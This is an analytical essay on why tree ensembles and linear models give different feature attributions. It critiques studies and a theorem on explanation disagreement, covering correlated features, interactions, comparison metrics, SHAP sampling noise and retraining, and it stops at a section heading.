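Accuracy does not always show which shape is right. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) constructed a curve that a straight line and a single step fit equally badly, with identical average squared errors. The curve is $\text{sign}(x)|x|^{0.366}$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line has a slope of 1.27, and the best step jumps from −0.73 to 0.73. At $x=0.1$, the line credits the feature with 0.13 and the step credits it with 0.73, while the true value is 0.43. If both models also credited a second feature with 0.4, the second feature would rank first with the line and second with the step.

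Curved effects can also move credit to features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with a US mortality dataset of 14,407 people and 79 features. They kept the real features but simulated the outcome so that its log-odds depended only on age and body mass index. Age had a linear effect. The effect of body mass index ranged in eleven steps from linear to a U-shape centred on the average, and the two features did not interact in the log-odds. They then trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on each version of the outcome and added up the attributions to the 77 irrelevant features.

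The logistic regression gave more credit to irrelevant features as the effect became more curved. A straight line cannot follow a U-shape. If the values are symmetric around the bottom of the U, the best line is flat and body mass index gets no credit. But some of the other features are related to age and body mass index in non-linear ways, so a weighted sum of them can approximate part of the curve. Using them made the logistic regression slightly more accurate but moved much of its weight to the wrong features. The boosted trees used only age and body mass index at every level of curvature.

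The models learned from the exact simulated probabilities rather than noisy yes-or-no outcomes, which favored the trees by leaving them little noise to overfit. Even so, the logistic regression predicted better than the trees until the effect was fairly curved. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) describes a similar experiment, in which a logistic regression again credited an irrelevant feature more as the curvature increased, while XGBoost did not.

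An analyst therefore cannot infer interactions just because a tree ensemble beats a linear model. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (2023) gives five situations in which trees with several splits outperform trees with only one for reasons other than an interaction.

### Correlated features

So far, the linear model has credited the wrong features because it could not represent the true function. When features are correlated, two models can credit different features even if both can represent the true function.

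Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, $x_3$ is unrelated to them, and all three have a mean of zero. The data support a total weight of 1 on the two copies and 0.7 on $x_3$, but do not determine how to divide the 1 between the copies. Most software for linear models adds a penalty on large weights, and the form of the penalty can determine the division. A *ridge* penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 and 1 for a single weight of 1, so ridge divides the weight equally. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains that each of $k$ identical features gets $1/k$ of the weight that one would get alone. A *lasso* penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for either division. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods*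 reports that in practice lasso tends to keep one of a set of correlated features and drop the others.

If we ignore the slight shrinkage that both penalties cause, a person one unit above the mean on every feature has marginal attributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 under ridge, and 1, 0 and 0.7 under lasso if lasso keeps $x_1$. The two models give every real person the same score but have different top features. Both are linear, so the model class alone does not determine the attributions. The main linear model in Thackshanaramana's experiments was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, and this penalty tends to spread credit over correlated features.

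Boosting can instead favor one of two correlated features. Suppose that features A and B are strongly correlated and equally useful. The first tree has to split on one of them, and which one depends on chance variation in the data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this choice then reinforces itself. If the first tree splits on A, it removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both are less useful to later trees. But according to the paper, A keeps a small advantage in predicting the remaining errors and accumulates more splits as training continues.

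The same researchers estimate the size of the effect in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a paper whose main theorem concerns whether any ranking can be both faithful to a model and stable. Let $r$ be the correlation between A and B. Once A is known, a fraction $1-r^2$ of the variance of B remains. They assume that later trees split on A and B in the ratio of 1 to $1-r^2$, and that a feature's credit is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio of A's credit to B's is then

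$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

At $r=0.9$ the ratio is 5.26, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. The proof checker Lean has verified that the formula follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not describe real boosting. Caraker and colleagues tested whether they do, using XGBoost models of 100 trees trained on 2,000 simulated cases with two groups of five correlated features. A tree's *depth* is the largest number of questions on any path through it.

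| | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ | $r=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The favoured feature gets more splits, but at high correlations the measured ratios are far below the prediction. At depth 3 the correlation hardly matters, probably because each tree contains up to seven splits, spread over the group. At depth 10 the ratio is above 2 when the correlation is only 0.3, so most of the imbalance there must have another cause. Caraker and colleagues attribute it to overfitting.

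One reason for the shortfall is that a single question captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best single question captures $2/\pi$ of the variance, about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore replace $r^2$ in the formula with $\alpha r^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction captured. With a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.60, the corrected formula gives 1.95 for one-question trees at $r=0.9$, close to the measured 1.99. The corrected formula does not fit the depth-10 results well, and Caraker and colleagues do not report an $\alpha$ for them.

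The original assumption also seems doubtful because it gives A its full signal in every round, although the earlier trees have already used some of it. If A and B each carry some information of their own, a thorough fit to A leaves B as the more useful feature, which should shift later trees back towards B. The derivation also assumes that each tree makes only a small correction, whereas the test used the full correction (a learning rate of 1). Finally, the table counts splits, not SHAP values. On a breast cancer dataset with trees of depth 6, the credit per split varied from feature to feature by about two-thirds of its mean, so split counts are a rough guide to attributions.

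The companion study of first-mover bias used SHAP values directly. Its simulated data had 50 features in ten groups of five, with the same true effect for every feature in a group. The researchers measured how unequal the credit was within a group by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. In a single boosted model with about 15,000 trees, this measure rose from 0.17 for uncorrelated features to 0.28 at a correlation of 0.95. In an average over separately trained models, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.18. The gap supports the idea that building trees in sequence concentrates credit, though the effect is much smaller than a ratio of 5 or 10 would suggest. The large model also predicted worse than the others, even when the features were uncorrelated, so overfitting may explain some of the gap.

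In a random forest, the trees are trained independently, and B can be chosen whenever A is not in the random subset of features considered for a split. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio of credit between equally useful features approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. They give no formula for neural networks, because the division of credit depends on the network's design and its random starting weights. For lasso, they claim that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation, which is too strong. If two features are equally useful and their correlation is below 1, the lasso problem has a single solution when data are unlimited. Swapping the two features leaves the problem unchanged, so their weights in that solution must be equal. Lasso's tendency to keep only one feature comes from limited data, near-perfect correlation or features that are not equally useful.

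Even a forest's more equal division of credit can be wrong. Biecek and colleagues simulated an outcome as a curved function of $3x_1+x_2$ plus noise. A third feature, $x_3$, had no effect, but every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. They tuned a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network until all four had the same error on test data. They compared the models with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature.

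- The linear model relied mainly on $x_1$, with a weight more than three times that on $x_2$, and had a small negative weight on $x_3$.
- The decision tree, with a maximum depth of 3, used only $x_1$.
- The random forest used all three features, and $x_3$ mattered about as much as $x_2$.
- The neural network relied about equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output first moved one way and then the other as $x_3$ increased.

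Biecek and colleagues chose the data and random seeds to make the errors match, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. The forest gave $x_3$ real weight only because it is correlated with the other two features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already found that a common importance measure for forests favours correlated features. They attributed this partly to the measure and partly to how the trees choose their splits.

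### A theorem that blames interactions

Thackshanaramana explains the difference between model classes by interactions between features alone. The theorem concerns the *agreement gap*, which is the average rank correlation between the attributions of two tree models minus the average between those of a tree model and a linear model, where the models in each pair give the same labels. If the true function contains at least one interaction, the gap is supposed to exceed some positive constant, however much data the models have, and never to shrink as interactions get stronger. According to the theorem, the gap can be zero only if the true function is additive (it has no interactions) or the two classes can represent the same functions.

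An additive function need not be linear, so tree and linear models can credit features differently even when the true function is additive. Thackshanaramana argues that they would be equivalent in that case, but the step example contradicts this. Suppose the true score is $\text{sign}(x_1)+1.2x_2+5x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other features and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best linear fit is $1.5x_1+1.2x_2+5x_3$. In both functions $x_3$ outweighs the other two features combined, so the labels match on every input. But the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in a different order for 16% of inputs, and the average rank correlation is about 0.92. Two tree models that had learned the true score would have a rank correlation of 1, so the gap is about 0.08 even without interactions.

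The theorem also fails in the other direction, because there can be a strong interaction and no gap. Let the true score be $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\alpha x_1x_2$, with two independent features that each have a mean of zero. The best linear fit is $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$. Since the Shapley value divides the product equally, the attributions in the true function are

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac12\alpha x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\tfrac12\alpha x_1x_2.$$

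The difference between the two attributions is $\beta_1x_1-\beta_2x_2$, as in the linear model. The product raises or lowers both by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is 1 for any $\alpha$, but the theorem's proof requires it to be at most $1-c|\alpha|$ for some positive constant $c$.

Ranking the features by absolute size makes no difference here if the cut-off is the average score. The sign of $\phi_1^2-\phi_2^2$, which equals $(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1+\phi_2)$, shows which attribution is larger in size. The first factor is the same in both models. The second is the score minus its average, so its sign determines the label. So whenever the two models give the same label, they rank the two features in the same order by size.

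The proof counts the cases in which a feature's attribution is positive in one model and negative in the other, and wrongly assumes that the features change rank in all of them. The bound also depends on the units of measurement. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies $\alpha$ by 1,000 without changing any attribution, and for a large enough $\alpha$ the bound falls below −1, the lowest value a rank correlation can take.

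The half of the proof that deals with two tree models has a separate problem. The reasoning there is that because the two models give the same labels, their attributions become the same as the data grow. As explained earlier, that holds for exact conditional attributions of labels but not for attributions of scores. Explaining labels throughout would not save the theorem, because the argument uses nothing specific to trees except the method for computing attributions. The same argument would show that the attributions of a tree model and a linear model with the same labels also become the same, which would make the gap zero.

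Thackshanaramana also says that "virtually every real tabular dataset with correlated features" satisfies the theorem's condition. But correlation is about how the features vary together, while interaction is about how the outcome depends on them. For example, two copies of the same credit record are perfectly correlated, but a score that adds them has no interaction. Conversely, features can be independent and still interact, as in the pure interaction $x_1x_2$. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes *synergy*, where features have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, from *redundancy*, where they carry the same information. Both can change an attribution, but a high correlation is not evidence of synergy.

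Laberge and colleagues prove that interactions are necessary for a different kind of disagreement, in which several explanation methods conflict about one model. If the model has no interactions, SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance all give consistent accounts of it. This result does not apply to disagreements that arise when one method is used on two models.

Only a weaker claim than the theorem's still holds, which is that interactions are enough to make tree and linear models credit different features in many settings, even with unlimited data. This happens in the three-feature example because the product moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ past a third feature that is not part of it. The observed difference between classes does not depend on the proof. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), for instance, compared several model classes and found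 the lowest agreement over the full ranking between logistic regression and boosted trees.

A difference between the attributions of a linear model and a boosted tree ensemble does not prove that the data contain interactions. An analyst can check by training a third model, a boosted ensemble of trees with one split each, which can represent thresholds and curves but not interactions. If its attributions differ from the linear model's in the same way as the full ensemble's do, interactions are not needed to explain the difference. If they match the linear model's, an interaction is a more likely cause. The test is less informative when features are strongly correlated, because the third model may divide credit among them differently for unrelated reasons. The analyst would first have to retrain each model several times to see how much its attributions vary.

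## How often the top-ranked features differ

The examples so far prove that models of different classes can credit different features, but not that real models often do. Counting how often this happens requires a rule for when two lists of attributions agree, and the same two lists can agree under one common rule and disagree under another.

### Comparing two lists of attributions

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists who use attributions at work what makes two explanations disagree. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical part of an explanation, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen cared whether each top feature raised or lowered the prediction, and 18 cared about the order. Twenty-four thought attribution values were not comparable between methods. The interviews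 were about two attribution methods applied to one model, but the measures Krishna and colleagues then defined work just as well for one method applied to two models.

The simplest measure is *top-k overlap*, the share of one model's top $k$ features that are also in the other's top $k$. Analysts usually rank features by the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign. If two top-three lists have one feature in common, the overlap is 1/3. Some studies instead use *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. In this example it is 1/5.

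Rank correlation uses the whole list. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in two lists of $n$ features, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical lists have a correlation of 1, reversed lists have a correlation of −1, and unrelated lists average about 0. The analyst can rank features by absolute value or by signed value. A signed ranking runs from the feature that raises the score most to the one that lowers it most, so a strongly negative feature comes last, below features that hardly matter.

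Suppose two models have the following attributions for one loan applicant, in percentage points of default risk. Both lists add up to 6, so the models give this applicant the same score if their average predictions are the same.

| Feature | Tree ensemble | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Outside risk score | 11 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 6 | 6 |
| Card balance | 2 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | −1 | −8 |
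| Income | −3 | −3 |
| Savings | −9 | −1 |

The rank correlation between the two models' attributions is 0.54 for signed values and −0.83 for absolute sizes. By absolute size, the top three features for the trees are the outside score, savings and missed payments. For the logistic regression they are card balance, credit history and missed payments, so the lists share only missed payments. But if the bank reports the three features that raised the applicant's risk most, both models give the same three in a different order.

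The signed correlation is positive only because the models match on which features raise the risk and which lower it. Within each group, the order is reversed from one model to the other. Matching directions therefore raise the correlation between signed rankings, even when completely different features matter most in each model. Thackshanaramana's published code ranks signed values.

The *disagreement rate* is the share of pairs of models that make the same prediction but whose rank correlation falls below a threshold, which Thackshanaramana sets at 0.5. The two models in the table would count as disagreeing if the analyst ranked features by the size of their values, but not if the analyst ranked them by signed value. At a correlation of 0.5, two rankings typically put about two-thirds of all pairs of features in the same order, so Thackshanaramana's description of 0.5 as the point below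 which rankings are "more dissimilar than similar" is too strong.

### Cases on which all the models agree

Thackshanaramana used 24 public datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields, with between 4 and 856 features and between 208 and 45,211 cases. The five model types were XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosting program), random forest and logistic regression, all with default settings. Thackshanaramana trained each type on every dataset with three random seeds, which produced 360 trained models. The study set aside a fifth of the data for testing and kept only the test cases that all five models labeled the same way, on average 68.3% of them. It then compared the SHAP values of all ten pairs of models on each of these cases, which gave 93,510 rank correlations.

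| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosted ensembles | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| A boosted ensemble and the random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Any tree ensemble and the logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The overall mean was 0.676 for pairs of tree ensembles and 0.415 for a tree ensemble paired with the logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

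Model class is still only a rough guide to how well two models' explanations match. A randomly chosen pair of tree models has a higher correlation than a randomly chosen pair of one tree model and one linear model about 75% of the time. Methods within a class also differ. Replacing one of two boosted ensembles with a random forest lowers the average correlation by about 0.12, compared with about 0.30 for a logistic regression.

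Of all the pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5 and 18.0% had a correlation below 0.3. The 35.4% figure depends heavily on the threshold. The median correlation was 0.615, so a threshold of 0.6 would have counted nearly half of the pairs as disagreeing. Thackshanaramana gives a disagreement rate of 55.6% for tree-linear pairs. Since six of the ten pairs for each case are tree-tree pairs, their rate must be about 22% if both figures cover the same datasets.

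In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features also differed, and in 8.0% none matched. Among tree-linear pairs, 87.6% differed in at least one. The same arithmetic as before gives about 70% for tree-tree pairs, so two tree ensembles that agree on a label usually have different top-three lists too. The difference between classes looks much smaller by this measure than by rank correlation.

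Two models can fail this test just because their third and fourth features change places. Sharing none of the top three is a far more serious disagreement, and it happened much less often than it would by chance. With 20 features, two random sets of three have nothing in common about 60% of the time. With four or five features, they always share at least one. Thackshanaramana does not report how often the first feature differed, which an applicant who receives a single main reason would want to know.

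### Differences between datasets and methods

The disagreement rate ranged from 12.3% on a four-feature dataset for detecting forged banknotes to 61.4% on CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 features. Thackshanaramana gives an interval of ±0.31 around the average rate of 35.4% and attributes its width to differences between datasets. Taken literally, the interval runs from about 4% to 66%, so the average poorly predicts the rate on any particular dataset. In datasets with more than 50 features, the mean correlation between trees and the logistic regression fell to 0.287.

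Thackshanaramana takes this as support for the theorem about interactions, assuming that datasets with more features have more interactions. The length of the lists could also be responsible. A tree ensemble may never split on most of the 856 features, and a marginal calculation then gives those features an attribution of exactly zero. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty gives nearly every feature some small weight. The rank correlation then depends largely on the order of hundreds of features that hardly affect either model's score, so it can be low even if the top features match.

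Other linear models gave similar results. Thackshanaramana also tried ridge classifiers with three penalty strengths, an elastic net (which combines the ridge and lasso penalties) and a linear support vector machine, which is fitted to leave the widest gap between two groups. The linear models had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another and 0.39 to 0.47 with the trees.

Neural networks fit the pattern less well. In a separate comparison, Thackshanaramana used tree models (XGBoost and a random forest), linear models (logistic regression and ridge), and simple neural networks.

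| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree, tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural, neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear, tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural, tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear, neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

For trees and linear models, the table supports Thackshanaramana's conclusion that explanations diverge wherever two models belong to different classes. But the average correlation between two neural networks is only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than between models from different classes, so knowing that both models are neural networks gives little assurance that their explanations will match. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result complicates the account and suspects that chance in training is the reason.

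Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that explanation in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained groups of 100 networks of the same design and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the random switching-off of units during training. Like Thackshanaramana, they compared attributions only when two models predicted the same class for the same input, but used four attribution methods designed or commonly used for neural networks instead of SHAP. On their three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally led to the lowest overlap in top features.

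The choice of attribution method also matters. LIME randomly alters a case, runs the model on the altered copies and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It uses the fitted coefficients as attributions. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to five of the datasets, the mean correlation was 0.658 for tree-tree pairs and 0.580 for tree-linear pairs. The gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the 0.261 gap found with SHAP. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME removes some of the difference between classes because it describes every model with a linear one. This explanation is plausible, but the SHAP figure comes from all 24 datasets, so the choice of datasets may account for part of the change.

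### What the restriction to agreed cases does to the sample

On average, at least one of the five models disagrees with the others on about a third of the test cases, so the models do not meet Thackshanaramana's own definition of equivalence, which requires agreement on every case in a dataset. The results therefore describe models that make the same prediction for one person but differ on other cases, as with the loan applicant whom both models refuse. They do not show how often explanations would differ between models that agree on every case.

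One advantage of the restriction is that all ten pairs of models are compared on the same cases, so the lower correlations for tree-linear pairs cannot be due to those pairs getting harder cases.

However, the remaining cases are not typical, because models with similar scores tend to give different labels to people close to the cut-off, and many borderline cases drop out. Thackshanaramana suggests that explanations disagree most near the boundary but reports no measurement of this. If this is true, the remaining cases understate how much attributions differ across the whole population. A different label from just one model is also enough to exclude a case, so the comparison of two tree ensembles leaves out people whom only the logistic regression labelled differently. These may include many people for whom an interaction changes the decision.

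When one outcome is rare, most cases where the models agree will have the common label. If a lender approves nearly all applicants, for example, the average will mainly reflect explanations of approvals, although refused applicants are usually the ones who need reasons.

The number of comparisons also makes the sample look larger than it is. Each case contributes ten pairs, so the 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases. A fifth of the data in the 24 datasets, taken three times, is about 61,000 cases. Only about 15% of these were compared, far fewer than the 68.3% on which the models agreed, and Thackshanaramana does not explain why the rest are missing.

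### Models with similar accuracy

Another group of studies compares models that are about equally accurate, whether or not they make the same predictions. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) extended the Rashomon set, which researchers usually build within one model class, to several classes. They considered boosted trees, two kinds of single decision tree, neural networks, support vector machines and elastic nets, with 8,000 random combinations of settings for each method. They then used a search algorithm to find models whose error was within 5% of the best model's.

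The nine tasks included recidivism, credit risk and breast cancer. For the classification tasks, the error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The margin is relative, so if the best score is 0.200, any model with a score up to 0.210 qualifies. Ewald and colleagues selected models by repeated cross-validation on two-thirds of the data. They used the remaining third to measure *permutation importance*, the increase in a model's error when the values of one feature are shuffled among the cases. They averaged it over ten shuffles and rescaled the results so that each model's most important feature had a value of 1.

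On a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no features, 338 models qualified. Just over half were boosted trees, but every class was represented. Ewald and colleagues also used TreeFARMS, a program that finds all the near-best models among small decision trees. The importance of priors..0, a feature based on the number of earlier offences, was close to 0 or 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most of the 338 models. An analyst who looked only at small trees would conclude that a good model either ignores this feature or depends on it almost entirely, even though most of the good models from other classes use it moderately.

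A likely reason is that a small tree makes only a few splits. If two features carry similar information, it can use one and ignore the other, while a boosted ensemble can use both. But the importance of priors..0 ranges from 0 to 1 among the small trees alone, so model class is not the only source of variation. The two sets also differ in accuracy. To be included, a small tree only had to perform nearly as well as the best small tree, which predicted less well than the best model overall. Some of the contrast may therefore come from including weaker models.

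Ewald and colleagues report that the choice of model class affected feature importance on all their datasets, though to different degrees. The clearest exception is Monk 2, an artificial logic puzzle. A neural network solved it perfectly, and the models in the mixed set agreed about the features. On Monk 2, bike rental prediction and car rating, only one class came within 5% of the best model, so an analyst who insists on that margin would not have to choose between classes. Several classes met it on the COMPAS and credit data.

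On the FICO credit data, the boosted trees and the logistic regression that Rudin and colleagues compared in 2024 relied most on different features. They also compared a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries and an additive risk model that first combines related features into subscores. The table shows how much each model's error measure rose when a feature was shuffled.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Credit inquiries in last six months | Share of card credit in use |
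|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Accuracy varied by two to three points between test samples, so it is hard to tell which model performs better. Yet the feature that matters most to the logistic regression makes no difference to the additive model. The table covers only three of the 23 features, and shuffling one feature barely reduces performance if others carry the same information. The additive model's low numbers may mean that it relies a little on each of many features.

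Both research designs show that good models can depend on different features, whether they come from different classes or the same one. Only Thackshanaramana's design can show that two models make the same prediction for a person and still credit different features. In the other design, the models may make different predictions for many individuals, and those cases may account for some of the difference in importance. Permutation importance also gives each feature a single value for the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the feature helped or hurt a particular applicant.

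Thackshanaramana's design uses a single default configuration of each method, so it cannot show how much explanations vary among equally good models of one class. It also does not hold accuracy fixed. The logistic regression was right in 79.2% of cases on average and XGBoost in 82.7%, so the logistic regression made about a fifth more errors. A 5% margin would probably have excluded it.

### SHAP rankings averaged over many cases

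Several studies apply SHAP to models with broadly similar accuracy and average the results over many cases. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and finds that the ranks of some features differ substantially between them.

The way a feature is coded can cause a very large difference in how much credit models give it. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, trained twelve types of classifier to predict which of 199 protein fragments from tumours would provoke an immune response. One feature was which of 173 genes a fragment came from. Models that gave each gene its own weight assigned this feature 68.7% to 81.7% of the total SHAP value, while tree-based models assigned it 3.7% at most. When González shuffled the gene labels, the first group of models assigned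 the meaningless labels just as large a share. The difference between the classes therefore came from giving each gene a separate yes-or-no column, and was not evidence that the two groups had found different biological patterns.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* shows on real data how the choice of measure affects the apparent agreement between models. Its six models predicted whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea, with average accuracies between 83.3% and 86.8%. The rank correlations between their average SHAP importances, over all 47 features, were between 0.83 and 0.98, which indicates close agreement. But the Jaccard similarity of their top-five lists averaged only 0.44, roughly equivalent to sharing three features out of five, and the least similar pair shared just one. The minor features raised the rank correlation, because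 most of the 47 had little importance in every model.

The logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks gave much of the credit to the destination country and the type of product, while the tree ensembles and the largest neural network mostly credited the shipment's quantity, price, weight and value. In this case, a model's flexibility seems to have mattered more than whether it was a neural network.

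These averages do not determine which feature each model credits most in a particular case. The same study examined one shipment of test kits to Nigeria. All six models gave a probability of almost 1 that it would go by air, and the destination, Nigeria, had the largest positive SHAP value in every model, even though their overall rankings differed.

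## Separating the effect of model class from other causes

When a tree ensemble and a logistic regression both reject an applicant but credit different features, model class is only one possible reason. The analyst may have used a different explanation method for each model, or a method whose results vary from run to run. Retraining can change the attributions even within one class, and software defaults can give two models different settings. Studies that compare classes often change several of these factors at once.

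### Different explanation methods

Krishna and colleagues used six methods to explain the same neural network's predictions on a seven-feature version of the COMPAS data. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which is SHAP's general-purpose sampling method. The other four use the network's gradient, meaning how fast its score changes as each feature changes. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Noise is an unlikely cause, because they either increased the number of samples until the explanations settled or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended.

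Explanation methods can disagree about the same model even when all are applied correctly. Suppose a linear model's score is $2x_1+x_2$, an applicant has $x_1=1$ and $x_2=4$, and the background averages are 0 and 3.5. The gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. Gradient×Input multiplies these by the applicant's values to get 2 and 4, so $x_2$ ranks first. SHAP gives 2 and 0.5, which puts $x_1$ first again. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change, Gradient×Input compares the applicant with zero, and SHAP compares the applicant with the average.

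The remaining two methods are variants of these. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case, which gives the plain gradient in a linear model. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case, and in a linear model it matches Gradient×Input when the baseline is zero. Krishna and colleagues found the same two pairs on the COMPAS data, including for nonlinear models. SmoothGrad consistently agreed with the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient×Input, but the two pairs did not agree with each other.

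Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participant used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

### Sampling noise with a fixed model

Even a single explanation method can give different results for the same model if it relies on random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) with an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. They explained each prediction five times with KernelSHAP, drawing a new random sample of 100 background cases each time. The table shows how often two runs had different top features for the same person.

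| Dataset | Test cases | Share of pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% |

KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 evaluations was enough to cover every subset of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so the instability there must come from the background samples. Only 6.7% of borrowers in these data defaulted, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. The set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background cases, but in only 19% with 1,600.

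An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Some analysts replace the random sample with a fixed number of cluster centres, which makes repeated runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features computed with cluster centres differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

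Thackshanaramana tried to rule out noise by measuring how much the attributions varied for a single model. For KernelSHAP the variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But variance measures the size of changes, and even small changes can reorder features. Hwang and colleagues found that the distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded their benchmark for random variation, even on data where the top three features often changed. The variance between models also includes any difference in units, which could inflate it.

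### Retraining and changes of settings

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) studied how much explanations vary within one model class, using COMPAS and a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. For each split of the data into training and test sets, Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regressions, averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over the test set for each model, and clustered the models by these averages. The explanations formed two clusters on all ten splits of both datasets, although accuracy hardly varied.

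Bensmail also varied the strength of the ridge penalty across the 1,000 runs, with the largest value 10,000 times the smallest. When the penalty was fixed, all the runs produced a single cluster, as expected, because the training program was deterministic and each penalty strength has exactly one best solution. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an analyst changing a setting, rather than the effect of ordinary retraining.

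As a control, Bensmail generated data with uncorrelated features and a known linear rule. Varying the penalty again split the explanations into groups, and Bensmail concluded that correlation was not necessary for the effect. But the clustering method may have created these groups. It subtracts the average list of attributions from each run's list and rescales the result to length 1. If a stronger penalty shrinks every weight in proportion, all runs rank the features identically. Yet the method moves every list with larger values than the average to one point and every list with smaller values to the opposite point, producing two perfectly separated clusters with the same ranking. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights in this way in a linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a logistic regression behaves much the same.

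On the tumour data, Bensmail reports a real change in emphasis, with one cluster crediting measurements of size more and the other crediting measurements of shape and variability more. But Bensmail's explanation of what separates the clusters is doubtful. Bensmail argues that different penalties alone don't explain the clusters, because both contain nearly the full range of penalty strengths, with similar averages. Yet within a split, only the penalty could change the model, so it must determine the cluster. An error in matching runs to their penalties would explain the pattern.

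The models in the two clusters also make different predictions. On one split of the tumour data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each cluster. Their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of about 170 test cases, and for one malignant tumour they were 0.72 and 0.04.

Bensmail also found two groups of explanations among random forests, whose predictions varied less. Those runs differed in random seed, number of trees, depth and other settings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed. Hwang and colleagues varied the seed separately. Retraining a model generally changed its explanations more than drawing new background data did on German Credit and Diabetes, but new background data had the greater effect on their two larger datasets.

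### The same-split experiment

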